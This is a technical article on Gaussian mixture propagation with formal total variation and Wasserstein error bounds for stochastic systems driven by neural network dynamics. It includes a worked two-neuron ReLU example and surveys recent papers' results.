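# Gaussian mixture propagation with formal error bounds through neural network dynamics

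## The problem, the mixture and the two distances

Gaussian mixture propagation predicts where a random system will be several steps from now. It suits systems that move in discrete steps, where a known rule maps the current state to the next, with a random disturbance added. The method represents the predicted probability distribution over states as a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, called components, whose weights add up to one. Formal versions of the method also give an error bound, which is a proven upper limit on the distance between the mixture and the true distribution.

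The need arises largely because engineers use neural networks to control machines and to model those whose physics is hard to write down, such as soft robots. Calculating the probability that such a machine hits an obstacle within the next ten steps requires the distribution of its state at each step, but for almost every network nobody can write that distribution down exactly. Control engineers have approximated such distributions for decades, usually without stating how large the error might be. Most papers that prove a bound on the distance between the true distribution and a Gaussian mixture date from 2024 or later, and many come from a circle of researchers around Luca Laurenti at Delft University of Technology.

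### The system

The state at step k is a list of n real numbers, x(k): an angle and a speed for a pendulum, two coordinates and a heading for a car. It moves according to

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k)

where f is a fixed function and w(k) is the noise, a random vector that is fresh at every step and independent of everything before it. In the basic case the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a known covariance matrix Σ. The starting state x(0) is random too, with a known distribution.

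A neural network can enter f in two ways. In the first, f is a learned model of the machine. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, call this a neural network dynamic model: a trained network predicts the next state, noise is added, and the result becomes the network's next input. In the second, the network is a controller π that picks the action u = π(x). If g(x, u) is the next state of the plant (the machine under control) after action u, then the closed loop follows f(x) = g(x, π(x)). As Mazouz and colleagues point out, a network model combined with a network controller is itself a larger network, so a method that handles the first case also handles this loop.

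The equation rests on two assumptions. First, the noise is added to f and does not depend on the state, which rules out, for example, a sensor that gets noisier at high speed. Second, the network's weights are fixed, so networks with random weights need separate treatment.

### What one step does to a distribution

Suppose the state now has distribution P. One step changes P in two stages.

The first stage is the pushforward, f#P: the distribution of f(x) when x comes from P. The probability that f(x) lands in some set A is the probability that x was one of the points that f sends into A. The second stage adds the noise. The distribution of a sum of two independent random vectors is the convolution of their distributions, with the symbol ∗, so the exact rule, as it stands in Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive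 Noise*, is

P(k+1) = (f#P(k)) ∗ P(noise).

The same rule looks more familiar in densities. If someone knew that the state was exactly x, the next state would be Gaussian with mean f(x) and covariance Σ. Nobody knows x exactly, so one averages over it:

p(k+1)(y) = ∫ N(y; f(x), Σ) p(k)(x) dx

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. The exact next distribution is already a kind of Gaussian mixture, with infinitely many components, one for each possible x. Each component has the covariance of the noise. In practice, the integral is the difficult part.

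When f is linear, f(x) = Ax + b, the integral is harmless. A Gaussian with mean m and covariance V turns into another Gaussian, with mean Am + b and covariance AVAᵀ + Σ, and so it goes on forever. A nonlinear f breaks this at the first step, and a network with two neurons is enough to see it. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and zero otherwise, the most common building block of modern networks, and let

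f(x) = 0.8 [relu(x) − 0.5 relu(−x)].

The dynamics multiply positive states by 0.8 and negative states by 0.4. The initial state x(0) has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the added noise has standard deviation 0.1.

The pushforward consists of two half-Gaussians joined at zero, with standard deviation 0.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Each half carries probability one half, so the left half is taller, and the density drops by a factor of two at zero. The noise smooths out this jump, but the density remains skewed. The state at step 1 has mean 0.080, although the initial state and the noise both have mean zero, and its right tail is much longer than its left, so it is not Gaussian. In this toy case, one can still write the density at step 1 using the normal distribution function. The density at step 2 is an integral involving that skewed density, and it has no similarly simple formula.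 Adams and colleagues test their method on a pendulum model with two hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each, where even the density at step 1 has no such formula.

A distribution can also split in two, which is more severe than becoming lopsided. This happens with the same starting state when f is a single steep neuron, f(x) = tanh(5x). More than half of the probability lands above 0.9 or below −0.9, and after the noise is added the density has two peaks, near −1 and +1, with a shallow valley between them. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance peaks at zero, in the middle of the valley, where its density is about three times the true density.

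That last approximation is called moment matching, because it carries forward only the mean and covariance (the first two moments) and treats the distribution as Gaussian. Splitting also happens without a contrived neuron. One benchmark of Adams and colleagues multiplies every state by 0.8 at each step and rotates it by 22.5 degrees, anticlockwise in the left half of the plane and clockwise in the right half. Both pieces are linear, but the cloud of states still ends up in two clumps. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) shows a state distribution that has become bimodal (two-peaked) by the tenth step.

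There is some evidence that predicting a second hump in the state distribution matters for control, but it is mixed. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) compares controllers that plan ten or fifteen steps ahead, act once and plan again. One controller predicted the state as a single Gaussian and another as a mixture, under noise that itself had two humps. On a task with two obstacles, over 20 noise sequences, the single-Gaussian controller's worst constraint violation averaged 0.29, while the mixture controller had none. In the second task, a robot had to get close to a line without crossing it. The mixture controller got closer, but its worst overshoot averaged 0.07, while the single-Gaussian controller kept its distance and never crossed. The better-shaped prediction made the controller less cautious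 on this task, which removed some needless caution but also some that was useful.

### Cells, locations and the mixture

All the work on mixtures with bounds avoids the integral in the same way, by replacing the infinitely many components of the exact distribution with finitely many. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, as do the Adams and Prattis papers.

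Begin by cutting the whole state space into N pieces, the cells R₁, …, R_N, and choose for each cell a single point to stand for it, its location cᵢ. Now take all the probability that the current distribution has in a cell and put it on the location. This operation is quantisation. It turns a smooth distribution into N weighted points:

probability P(Rᵢ) at the point cᵢ, for i = 1, …, N.

The definition does not require a location to lie inside its cell, although Figueiredo and colleagues remark in the 2025 paper that it is natural to choose one there.

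The next step is to apply f. For N weighted points this is trivial and exact, however nonlinear f is. It requires running the network once on each location and leaving the weights unchanged.

Last, add the noise. A point at f(cᵢ) plus Gaussian noise is a Gaussian centred at f(cᵢ). So the new approximate distribution is

P̂(k+1) = Σᵢ P̂(k)(Rᵢ) · N(f(cᵢ), Σ)

and this is a Gaussian mixture. (The hat marks an approximation.) Set beside the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, it is the same average with a sum in place of the integral. For the next step one starts again from P̂(k+1), with new cells if need be.

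Every component has the covariance of the noise, whatever f is, because each location is a point and all the width comes from the noise. Quantisation permanently discards the spread of the states inside a cell, and this loss shows up directly in the numbers below.

The shared covariance also has a benefit, and it lies in the weights. To compute P̂(k)(Rᵢ) one needs the probability that a Gaussian mixture puts in a cell, which for a cell of arbitrary shape is another awkward integral. Adams, Alwash and Laurenti (2025), in *discretize_distributions*, a paper about a software package for exactly this job, set out when it becomes easy. Let the cells be boxes whose sides line up with the principal axes of the covariance matrix. Measured along those axes, in units of standard deviations from the component's mean, a box runs from a₁ to b₁ in the first direction, from a₂ to b₂ in the second, and so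 on, and its probability is the product

[Φ(b₁) − Φ(a₁)] · [Φ(b₂) − Φ(a₂)] · …

with Φ the standard normal distribution function. If all the components share a covariance they share its axes, and one grid of boxes serves the lot. With a different orientation for every component there is in general no such grid.

Each step divides the old mixture among N cells and makes one new component per cell, so the number of components does not multiply from step to step. If the noise is itself a mixture, each location produces one component for every component of the noise. Prattis and colleagues use only three locations, so noise with two components gives them six. Every old component contributes to the probability of every new cell, so the number of cell probabilities to compute grows with the square of the size of the mixture. Figueiredo and colleagues identify this computation as the slowest part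 of their 2024 algorithm. The method also works when the noise is not Gaussian. Uniform noise, for example, gives a mixture of uniform distributions.

The placement of the cells and locations remains open. The 2024 paper uses boxes with the location at the centre, while Adams and colleagues choose the locations first and assign each point to the cell of its nearest location. This choice greatly affects the number of components needed, especially in higher dimensions.

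### The two-neuron network, worked through

For the ReLU network above, cutting the line at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives four cells. Each cell's location is the mean of the starting distribution within that cell.

| Cell | Probability | Location | Mean of new component |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 0.159 | −0.763 | −0.305 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.341 | −0.230 | −0.092 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.341 | 0.230 | 0.184 |
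| above 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.763 | 0.610 |

The cuts are one standard deviation either side of the mean, which gives the familiar probabilities. The last column is f applied to the locations in the third column, which multiplies the two negative locations by 0.4 and the two positive ones by 0.8. The approximate distribution of x(1) is then a mixture of four Gaussians, with means from the last column, the probabilities as weights, and a standard deviation of 0.1 each.

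For this one step, we can compare the approximation with the exact answer. Both have a mean of 0.080. The means need not agree in general, but they do here because f is linear on each cell (its only kink is at zero, where there is a cut) and each location is the mean of its cell. The approximate variance is too small, at 0.092 against a true 0.104. The missing 0.012 is the spread within the cells, which the quantisation discards.

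The mixture's shape is much less accurate than its mean and variance. The true density has a single peak, but the mixture has a separate hump near 0.61, where the fourth component is isolated from the others, and a dip before it. At x = 0.42, in the dip, the mixture has density 0.19 and the true density is 0.58. The mixture gives a probability of 0.063 that the state lies between 0.3 and 0.5, while the correct value is 0.121. So a mixture can have exactly the right mean and a fairly accurate variance, and still give only about half the correct probability for an ordinary interval. Four components are very few, and with finer cells the humps would merge.

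The second step keeps the same cuts and computes how much of the four-component mixture's probability falls in each cell. The weight of the top cell, for instance, is 0.159 times the share of the fourth component that lies above 0.5, plus a small contribution from the third. The four weights are 0.004, 0.446, 0.413 and 0.137.

The lowest cell is almost empty. The network pulls negative states in strongly, so cells that suited the starting distribution no longer suit this one, and the published algorithms choose new cells at each step. Worse, the weights are already wrong before the second quantisation adds any error. The true probabilities of those four cells at step 1 are 0.013, 0.453, 0.422 and 0.113, and the mixture puts less than a third of the correct probability on states below −0.5. A valid bound must include both this error, propagated through f, and the new error from the second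 step.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

To bound an error one first has to say what the error is. Two definitions are in use, and they can disagree completely.

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance lies between 0 and 1. When both distributions have densities, it equals half the area between the two density curves. In the worked example, the event "between 0.3 and 0.5" has probability 0.121 under one distribution and 0.063 under the other, so the distance at step 1 is at least 0.058. It may well be larger, since another event could show a bigger gap. A bound on this distance is useful because it covers every event, including those nobody thought of beforehand. If the distance is at most 0.05,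 the mixture's probability for any event about the state at that step is within five percentage points of the true probability.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. Think of P as a heap of sand and of Q as the heap one wants. A plan, or coupling, says how much sand goes from each place x to each place y. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = ( least possible average of ‖x − y‖^ρ )^(1/ρ)

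The average runs over all the sand, and the order ρ is at least 1. With ρ = 1, the result is the average distance the sand moves. With ρ = 2, which the experiments use, it is the root mean square distance, which gives more weight to sand that moves far. The result has the same units as the state, metres if the state is a position, and has no upper limit.

This definition suits quantisation, since moving the contents of each cell to its location is a transport plan, and its cost is therefore an upper bound on the minimum cost. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason for choosing this distance that two distributions close in it have similar moments. In particular, the distance between their means is at most the Wasserstein distance.

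The simplest example of how the two distances differ uses distributions with no spread. Suppose P puts all its probability on the point 0 and Q puts all of its probability on the point 0.001. The Wasserstein distance is 0.001, because all the probability moves by that amount. The total variation distance is 1, its largest possible value, because the event "the state is at most 0" is certain under P and impossible under Q. If the points were a thousand times closer, the total variation distance would still be 1. It falls to zero only when they coincide. Figueiredo and colleagues use this fact in the 2024 paper to explain why their bounds get worse as the noise gets smaller. If both points are given Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the total variation distance drops to 0.004, while the Wasserstein distance remains 0.001.

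Total variation can also be misleadingly small. If P is still concentrated at 0, and Q has probability 0.999 at 0 and 0.001 at 1,000, then the probability of any event differs by at most 0.001 between them. The two distributions are therefore almost the same in total variation, but their means differ by 1, and the Wasserstein distance is 1 for ρ = 1 and about 32 for ρ = 2.

So neither distance is stricter than the other. Two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance and still give an event very different probabilities, as the 2024 paper stresses, and they can be close in total variation with means that are far apart. A total variation bound is therefore more useful for the chance of crossing a line, and a Wasserstein bound for the expected position.

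### What a proved bound adds

Papers on this subject usually show two scatter plots side by side, one from simulating the system and one from the mixture that approximates it, and the two usually look alike. Researchers used Gaussian mixtures for this purpose well before anyone had error bounds for them, relying on such plots and on rules of thumb for placing the components.

We can also estimate the distance by Monte Carlo simulation, running the system many times and comparing the runs with the mixture. The estimate is useful evidence, but it has sampling error. For example, an event that happens once in a million runs will probably not show up in ten thousand. Adams and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that guarantees from samples hold only with high probability and depend on assumptions such as a bounded range of values or a low dimension.

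A formal bound is computed from the weights the mixture puts in its cells, the size of the noise, and limits on how much f can vary around each location. A theorem guarantees that the true distance is below this bound, even though the true distribution is unknown and never sampled. The bound can also be used to decide when to stop refining the cells. In the 2024 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues let the user set a tolerable error in advance, and the algorithm splits the cells that contribute most to the bound until it falls below that error.

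The proved bound may be far above the actual distance. In their 2025 paper, which uses weighted points instead of Gaussians for its approximations, Figueiredo and colleagues report both the proved bound and a sample-based estimate of the distance for several systems. For a small three-dimensional network, after ten steps, the estimate from half a million samples is 0.0099 and the proved bound is 0.160, about 16 times as large. For Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the estimate is 0.076 and the bound is 3.0, about 40 times as large. The Mountain Car approximation is very likely fine, but only the bound is proved, and a guarantee that the error is at most 3.0 is too weak for most purposes. Much of the research since then aims to bring the proved bound closer to the estimate.

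Every bound of this kind, however tight, compares the mixture only with the system in the equation. If f is a learned model that doesn't match the real machine, or if the real noise differs from the noise in the equation, the bound excludes that error unless someone has measured it separately and added it in.

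## The case for total variation

Most safety requirements limit the probability of an event. For example, the probability that a car is on the kerb at step 7 must be at most 0.05. Figueiredo and colleagues measure error in total variation in their 2024 paper because it directly bounds the error in such probabilities. If the mixture gives the kerb a probability of 0.02 and the proved distance is at most 0.01, the true probability is at most 0.03 and the car meets the requirement. The same bound applies to every other obstacle.

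A small Wasserstein distance gives no such assurance. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1, with the density 1 + sin(2πnx), which oscillates n times around the flat density. Its Wasserstein distance (of order 1) to the flat distribution is 1/(2πn), which shrinks to zero as n grows. But the crests always hold 82% of the probability, against 50% under the flat distribution, so the total variation distance stays at 0.32 for every n. Real obstacles don't consist of a hundred thin strips lined up with the crests, and the drawback of covering such unusual events is discussed below.

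Total variation also has no units. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) note in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that an invertible transformation of the state leaves the distance unchanged, and that no function of the state can increase it. This is convenient for a pendulum, whose state combines an angle with a speed. Recording the speed in degrees per second instead of radians per second changes a Wasserstein distance but not the total variation.

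Researchers in formal verification made the argument from events before anyone applied it to these mixtures. In *On approximation metrics for linear temporal model-checking of stochastic systems* (2014), Tkachev and Abate's first criterion for a distance between two random systems was that it should quantify the difference in specifications, such as the probability of reaching a target while avoiding a wall. They applied total variation to whole trajectories up to a fixed time, which covers events that involve several steps at once. They derived bounds for it from one-step behaviour, and found such results much harder to obtain for a Wasserstein-style distance. Bian and Abate, in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017), also used one-step transitions to bound the total variation between sequences of observations. The mixture theorem covers less, because it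 bounds the distribution at each step separately.

### The one-step theorem

Write s(x, c) for the total variation distance between the next state's distribution when the current state is x and its distribution when the current state is c. With additive Gaussian noise, this is the distance between two Gaussians of the same shape, one centred at f(x) and the other at f(c). The theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues is

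TV(P(k+1), P̂(k+1)) ≤ TV(P(k), P̂(k)) + Σᵢ P̂(k)(Rᵢ) · max{ s(x, cᵢ) : x in Rᵢ }.

The new error is at most the old error plus the sum, over all cells, of each cell's probability times the largest value of s in that cell. The error starts at zero because the initial distribution is known. The cell probabilities are the weights of the next mixture, so the algorithm already has them, and only the largest value of s in each cell takes further work.

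The proof uses a third distribution, P̃(k+1), obtained by moving the current mixture P̂(k) through the dynamics exactly, without any cells. Nobody can compute P̃(k+1), but it separates the inherited error from the new one. By the triangle inequality, the distance from P(k+1) to P̂(k+1) is at most the distance from P(k+1) to P̃(k+1) plus the distance from P̃(k+1) to P̂(k+1).

The distributions P(k+1) and P̃(k+1) come from different starting points, P(k) and P̂(k), by the same random rule. A fact that Devroye and colleagues recall makes this comparison short. For any two distributions one can draw a pair of states together, one from each, so that the two states differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation distance. Draw such a pair from P(k) and P̂(k), apply f to both, and add the same noise to both. States that were equal remain equal. The chance that they differ has not gone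 up, so the distance from P(k+1) to P̃(k+1) is at most the old error. (The 2024 paper gets the same result by manipulating integrals.)

That leaves the distance from P̃(k+1) to P̂(k+1). Both start from the mixture, but the exact rule sends a state x in cell Rᵢ to a Gaussian around f(x), while the approximation sends it to a Gaussian around f(cᵢ). At a point y their densities therefore differ by

Σᵢ ∫ over Rᵢ of [ N(y; f(x), Σ) − N(y; f(cᵢ), Σ) ] p̂(k)(x) dx.

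Moving the absolute value inside the integral cannot make the result smaller. Integrating over y and halving then turns each bracket into s(x, cᵢ), since total variation is half the area between two densities. Finally, we replace s(x, cᵢ) with its largest value in the cell. The remaining integral is the cell's probability, which gives the sum in the theorem.

A distribution on finitely many points is always at total variation distance 1 from a smooth distribution, because the event "the state is one of these points" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Gibbs and Su, in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, mention a random walk that never approaches its smooth limit in total variation for this reason. The theorem can still bound total variation after quantisation because it compares distributions only after the noise has spread out the points. It therefore cannot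 help anyone who wants to keep the points as the final approximation, an objection that Figueiredo and colleagues raise against it in their 2025 paper.

The old error enters the theorem with a factor of exactly one, and other ways of measuring error do worse. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2015) also divides the state space into cells, but it bounds the largest gap between the true density and the approximate one. In its one-dimensional example, the state is multiplied by a number *a* at each step before noise is added, and the error from ignoring distant states is multiplied by 1/*a*. This error bound grows exponentially when the system is stable, meaning *a* is less than one, because squeezing the states together makes every density taller, including the density of the error. Total variation measures areas,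 so squeezing does not affect it. The errors still add up from step to step, which limits how far ahead the bound remains useful.

### The formula for Gaussian noise

For two Gaussians with the same covariance, s has a simple formula. In one dimension, picture two identical bell curves whose means are m standard deviations apart. They cross halfway between the means, and to the left of the crossing the left-hand curve is higher everywhere. So the event on which they disagree most is "y lies to the left of the crossing". Its probability is Φ(m/2) under the left-hand curve and 1 − Φ(m/2) under the other. Subtracting gives

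s = 2Φ(m/2) − 1.

In higher dimensions one first rescales the space so that the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. This is an invertible transformation, so the distance does not change. The two bells then differ only along the line joining their means, and the one-dimensional formula applies with

m = √[ (f(x) − f(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(c)) ],

the distance between f(x) and f(c) in noise standard deviations. Devroye and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work, and the 2024 paper writes it with the error function, which amounts to the same thing. At m = 0.1 it gives 0.04, at m = 1 it gives 0.38, and at m = 4 it gives 0.95. For small m it is close to 0.4m.

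The formula increases with m, so the worst point in a cell is the one whose image under f is furthest from the image of the location. This reduces the problem to a question about f alone.

The theorem also covers other kinds of noise, if one can compute or bound s. For uniform noise, one can compute s from the overlap of two boxes. Noise whose covariance depends on the state is harder because there is no general formula for the distance between two Gaussians with different covariances, but Devroye and colleagues give upper bounds. In one dimension, their bound is 1.5 times the relative difference in variance, plus half the difference in means measured in standard deviations. A variance that changes by 10% across a cell can therefore add 0.15 to the bound on that cell's s, even if f is constant there.

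### The two-neuron network again

The four-cell approximation of the ReLU network, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives these contributions at the first step.

| Cell | Probability | Largest m | Largest s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 0.159 | unlimited | 1 | 0.159 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.341 | 1.08 | 0.411 | 0.140 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.341 | 2.16 | 0.720 | 0.246 |
| above 0.5 | 0.159 | unlimited | 1 | 0.159 |

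They sum to about 0.70. The two outer cells are infinite and f grows without limit on both, so f(x) can be arbitrarily many standard deviations from f(cᵢ), and each cell adds its whole probability to the bound. This happens even though almost no probability lies that far out, because the theorem uses the worst point in each cell. A network with bounded output would give a somewhat tighter bound.

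In this small example, the actual distance, computed numerically, is about 0.12. The bound is therefore nearly six times too large, and most of the excess comes from using the worst point in each cell. Averaging s over each cell instead, weighted by the actual probabilities of the states in it, lowers the total from 0.70 to 0.30. The remaining excess, from 0.30 to 0.12, comes from taking absolute values inside the integral, which prevents errors of opposite sign from cancelling. Figueiredo and colleagues identify removing the maximum as a way to tighten the bound. But averaging requires integrating s over each cell, and for a large network that integral is much harder to bound well than a single worst value.

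### Why small noise hurts

If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, every m would be ten times larger. Each s would then be practically 1, and so would the bound, making it uninformative.

Most of this problem comes from the mixture itself, not the theorem. With so little noise, the mixture consists of four narrow spikes, while the true distribution is spread smoothly over the line. The actual total variation distance between them is about 0.8, because the mixture assigns too little probability to the gaps between the spikes and the error in every gap adds to the distance.

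This also affects how to read the scatter plots in the 2024 paper. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that, for a car model with little noise, their mixture is empirically very close to the truth even where a tight bound is difficult to get. But suppose a mixture has components of standard deviation 0.05 spaced one unit apart along a line. Then 99.7% of its probability lies on 30% of the line, and its total variation distance from a flat distribution is at least 0.69. Samples from the two would still look the same in a scatter plot zoomed out far enough. If the true distribution were flat, this mixture would give nearly the right probability of hitting a wide obstacle but might not for a narrow one, and a bound that holds for every event must allow for that error.

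The method fails if the noise has no effect in some direction. For example, a plant model might compute the new position exactly from the old position and speed, and add noise only to the speed. The covariance matrix Σ then has no inverse. As Devroye and colleagues note, two Gaussians with this covariance are at total variation distance 1 if their means differ in the noiseless direction, however close the means are.

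### Where to put the cells

The contributions also show where finer cells would help most. The algorithm in the 2024 paper begins each step by finding a box that holds nearly all of the mixture's probability. Everything outside the box forms one outer cell, and the box is large enough that this cell's probability is small compared with the user's error tolerance. The algorithm then repeatedly halves the box along its axes until each cell holds about 1% of the probability, which makes cells smaller where the state is more likely to be.

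The algorithm then refines the grid by halving a cell along every axis if its contribution to the bound, P̂(k)(Rᵢ) times the largest s, exceeds a threshold γ. This makes four pieces in two dimensions and eight in three. The algorithm repeats this until the bound is low enough. The allowed error grows linearly over time, so after three of ten steps the bound can be at most three tenths of the total allowed error.

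In the running example, a threshold of 0.2 would select only the cell from 0 to 0.5. Cutting it at 0.25 and placing the new locations at the centres of the two halves reduces its contribution from 0.246 to 0.131, and the bound from 0.70 to 0.59. The outer cells have no midpoint and so cannot be halved, which is why the algorithm starts from a box. With a box from −1.5 to 1.5, the outer cells hold only 0.3% of the probability. Dividing the box into 12 equal cells gives a bound of 0.29, and 24 cells give 0.15.

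Figueiredo and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps, sufficiently fine cells make the bound as small as one likes, provided that a small change in x makes only a small change in the density of the next state. This condition holds when the noise is Gaussian and f is continuous. The proof uses equal cells in a large box, so it shows that a good enough set of cells exists, but not that the number of cells is practical.

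The rule is simple but can make more pieces than necessary. If f changes quickly in one direction and hardly at all in the others, two pieces would be enough, but the algorithm still makes 2ⁿ for an n-dimensional state, which is tolerable in three dimensions.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

Figueiredo and colleagues presented the paper at a control conference in Milan in December 2024. Its most informative experiment moves one system forward by a single step at four noise levels. The system has two coordinates and a polynomial f, and it is unstable because its second coordinate grows by 40% at each step, ignoring some small extra terms. These are the bounds at the largest and smallest noise levels.

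| Refinements | Bound, noise variance 1 | Components | Bound, noise variance 0.001 | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 121 | 0.471 | 127 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 485 | 0.279 | 509 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 1,937 | 0.151 | 2,033 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 7,667 | 0.078 | 8,108 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 26,288 | 0.039 | 32,213 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 31,070 | 0.020 | 127,220 |

Guaranteeing every probability to within two percentage points takes 121 components when there is plenty of noise and 127,220 when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. The Gaussian formula predicts this increase well. Dividing the variance by 1,000 divides the standard deviation by about 32, so the cells must be about 32 times narrower in each of two directions. This requires about 1,000 times as many cells, or 121,000. In three dimensions, the factor would be about 32,000.

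In most rows, using four times as many components roughly halves the bound, as expected. At variance 1, the last refinement has almost no effect because the average cell already contributes less than one ten-millionth and few cells remain above the threshold.

One step with 127,220 components is feasible, but a second step with as many cells would require about 16 billion cell probabilities, the square of that number. The multi-step experiments therefore must use a looser bound. They compare the cells produced by five refinements with the same number of equal-sized cells.

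| System | Steps | Refined cells, first to last step | Equal cells, first to last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two starting clusters | 10 | 0.004 to 0.061 | 0.007 to 0.092 |
| Polynomial | 7 | 0.004 to 0.099 | 0.006 to 0.179 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 5 | 0.004 to 0.041 | 0.003 to 0.048 |
| Dubins car | 5 | 0.028 to 0.198 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The Dubins car, a standard model of a car that steers while driving at constant speed, has three coordinates and is the hardest of the four systems. After one step, equal cells give a bound of 0.99, which is too loose to be useful, while refined cells give 0.028. Refinement matters much less on the two linear systems. With uniform noise it makes no difference on average, probably because the probability is already spread evenly, leaving few empty regions where cells could be saved. Equal cells are also a weak baseline, since other researchers had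 already used adaptive grids, though they had not designed them to reduce a proved bound.

A bound of 0.198 after five steps is a weak guarantee. If the mixture assigns a probability of 0.01 to an obstacle region, the true probability could be as high as 0.21. Adams and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, later wrote that these bounds generally become uninformative within a short horizon, and switched to the Wasserstein distance. Prattis and colleagues did the same in 2026. In *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025), Banse, Delimpaltadakis, Laurenti and colleagues keep total variation for the original reason, that it yields bounds on the probability of entering an unsafe set. They combine a bound that rises with time with one that falls as the system settles into its long-run distribution. Their approximation is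 a Markov chain on a finite set of cells, with transitions that depend on several past cells, so the result does not carry over directly to Gaussian mixtures.

### What a neural network would require

None of the four systems in the 2024 paper is a neural network. The theorem applies unchanged to networks, because it assumes only that f is continuous, but computing the largest m in each cell is difficult. For a polynomial or a car model, how much f changes across a small box can be calculated analytically. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has no form simple enough for this. Testing many points in the cell would not give a proven bound, because the worst point may lie between them.

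The theorem requires a guaranteed upper limit on how far f(x) can be from f(cᵢ) anywhere in the cell. Since s increases with m, an overestimate makes the bound looser but keeps it valid. The crudest way to get a limit is to use the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch any distance. In the running example that factor is 0.8, although the factor for negative states is only 0.4. Using 0.8 everywhere raises the bound from 0.70 to 0.81. Real networks can have Lipschitz constants far above their typical stretching, so it is worth computing a separate limit for each cell.

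Learned models create a second difficulty, which tighter bounds on f do not remove. Engineers often estimate the noise term from the network's prediction errors, so a more accurate network gives a smaller noise term, and the total variation bound then needs more cells.

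## The case for Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein bound does not get worse when a more accurate network shrinks the noise term. The bound does not depend on the noise size at the first step, and smaller noise usually tightens it at later steps because narrow components are easier to quantise.

Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) and Adams and colleagues, in their paper on additive noise, chose the Wasserstein distance mainly for other reasons. It limits the error in means and other moments, and it can shrink as the system runs. If f(x) = 0.5x, every distance halves at each step, so an inherited error of 0.1 becomes 0.05, while in the total variation theorem the old error always carries over in full. The comparison reverses for an unstable system such as f(x) = 2x, where an inherited Wasserstein error doubles at each step while the total variation bound still only adds the new error to the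 old.

### The cost of quantisation

The transport plan that moves the contents of every cell to its location has the cost

q = ( Σᵢ ∫ over Rᵢ of ‖x − cᵢ‖^ρ p(x) dx )^(1/ρ)

The Wasserstein distance between a distribution and its quantised version is therefore at most q. It equals q when each cell consists of the points nearest to its location, because every state then moves to the closest available location.

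Adams and colleagues worked out the integral for Gaussians in their 2024 paper on networks with random weights. Take ρ = 2 and a standard normal distribution, with density φ. A cell from l to u has

- probability π = Φ(u) − Φ(l),
- mean μ = [φ(l) − φ(u)] / π,
- variance ν = 1 + [l φ(l) − u φ(u)] / π − μ²,

and it contributes π [ν + (μ − c)²] to q². The second term disappears when the location c is the mean of the cell. In several dimensions, with a grid lined up with the axes of the covariance matrix, the squared errors along the axes simply add up, each multiplied by the variance in its direction. Adams and colleagues give this closed form as one reason for setting ρ = 2 in the additive-noise experiments. The other is that closeness for ρ = 2 guarantees closeness in second moments.

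The running example starts from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, and its top cell begins one standard deviation above the mean. With the standard deviation scaled to 1, the variance inside that cell is 0.199. Multiplying this by the cell's probability, 0.159, and by 0.5² gives a contribution of 0.0079. The bottom cell contributes the same, and the two middle cells contribute 0.0068 each. The total is 0.0294, and q is its square root, 0.171.

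The two outer cells are infinite, but they contribute only slightly more to the Wasserstein bound than the middle ones, because the Gaussian density falls much faster than the squared distance grows. In the total variation bound, these cells contributed their whole probability, 0.318 out of 0.70.

### One step from a known distribution

The next question is what f does to this error. Suppose that each cell has a slope coefficient αᵢ and an offset coefficient βᵢ such that, for every x in the cell,

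‖f(x) − f(cᵢ)‖^ρ ≤ αᵢ ‖x − cᵢ‖^ρ + βᵢ.

Write D for the quantised version of P. Figueiredo and colleagues then prove that

W(f#P, f#D) ≤ ( Σᵢ αᵢ ∫ over Rᵢ of ‖x − cᵢ‖^ρ p(x) dx + Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) βᵢ )^(1/ρ).

The proof adapts the same plan. Wherever the old plan moved probability from x to cᵢ, the new one moves it from f(x) to f(cᵢ). This turns f#P into f#D, so the ρ-th power of the distance between them is at most the integral of ‖f(x) − f(cᵢ)‖^ρ over all the cells. Substituting the inequality above gives the theorem. We call it the cell bound because each cell's coefficients need to hold only inside that cell.

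Adding noise cannot increase the distance, because both ends of a move can receive the same noise and stay as far apart as before. The cell bound therefore also covers the distance between the true distribution at step 1 and the Gaussian mixture.

For the ReLU network, f has slope 0.4 on the two negative cells and 0.8 on the two positive ones. No offsets are necessary.

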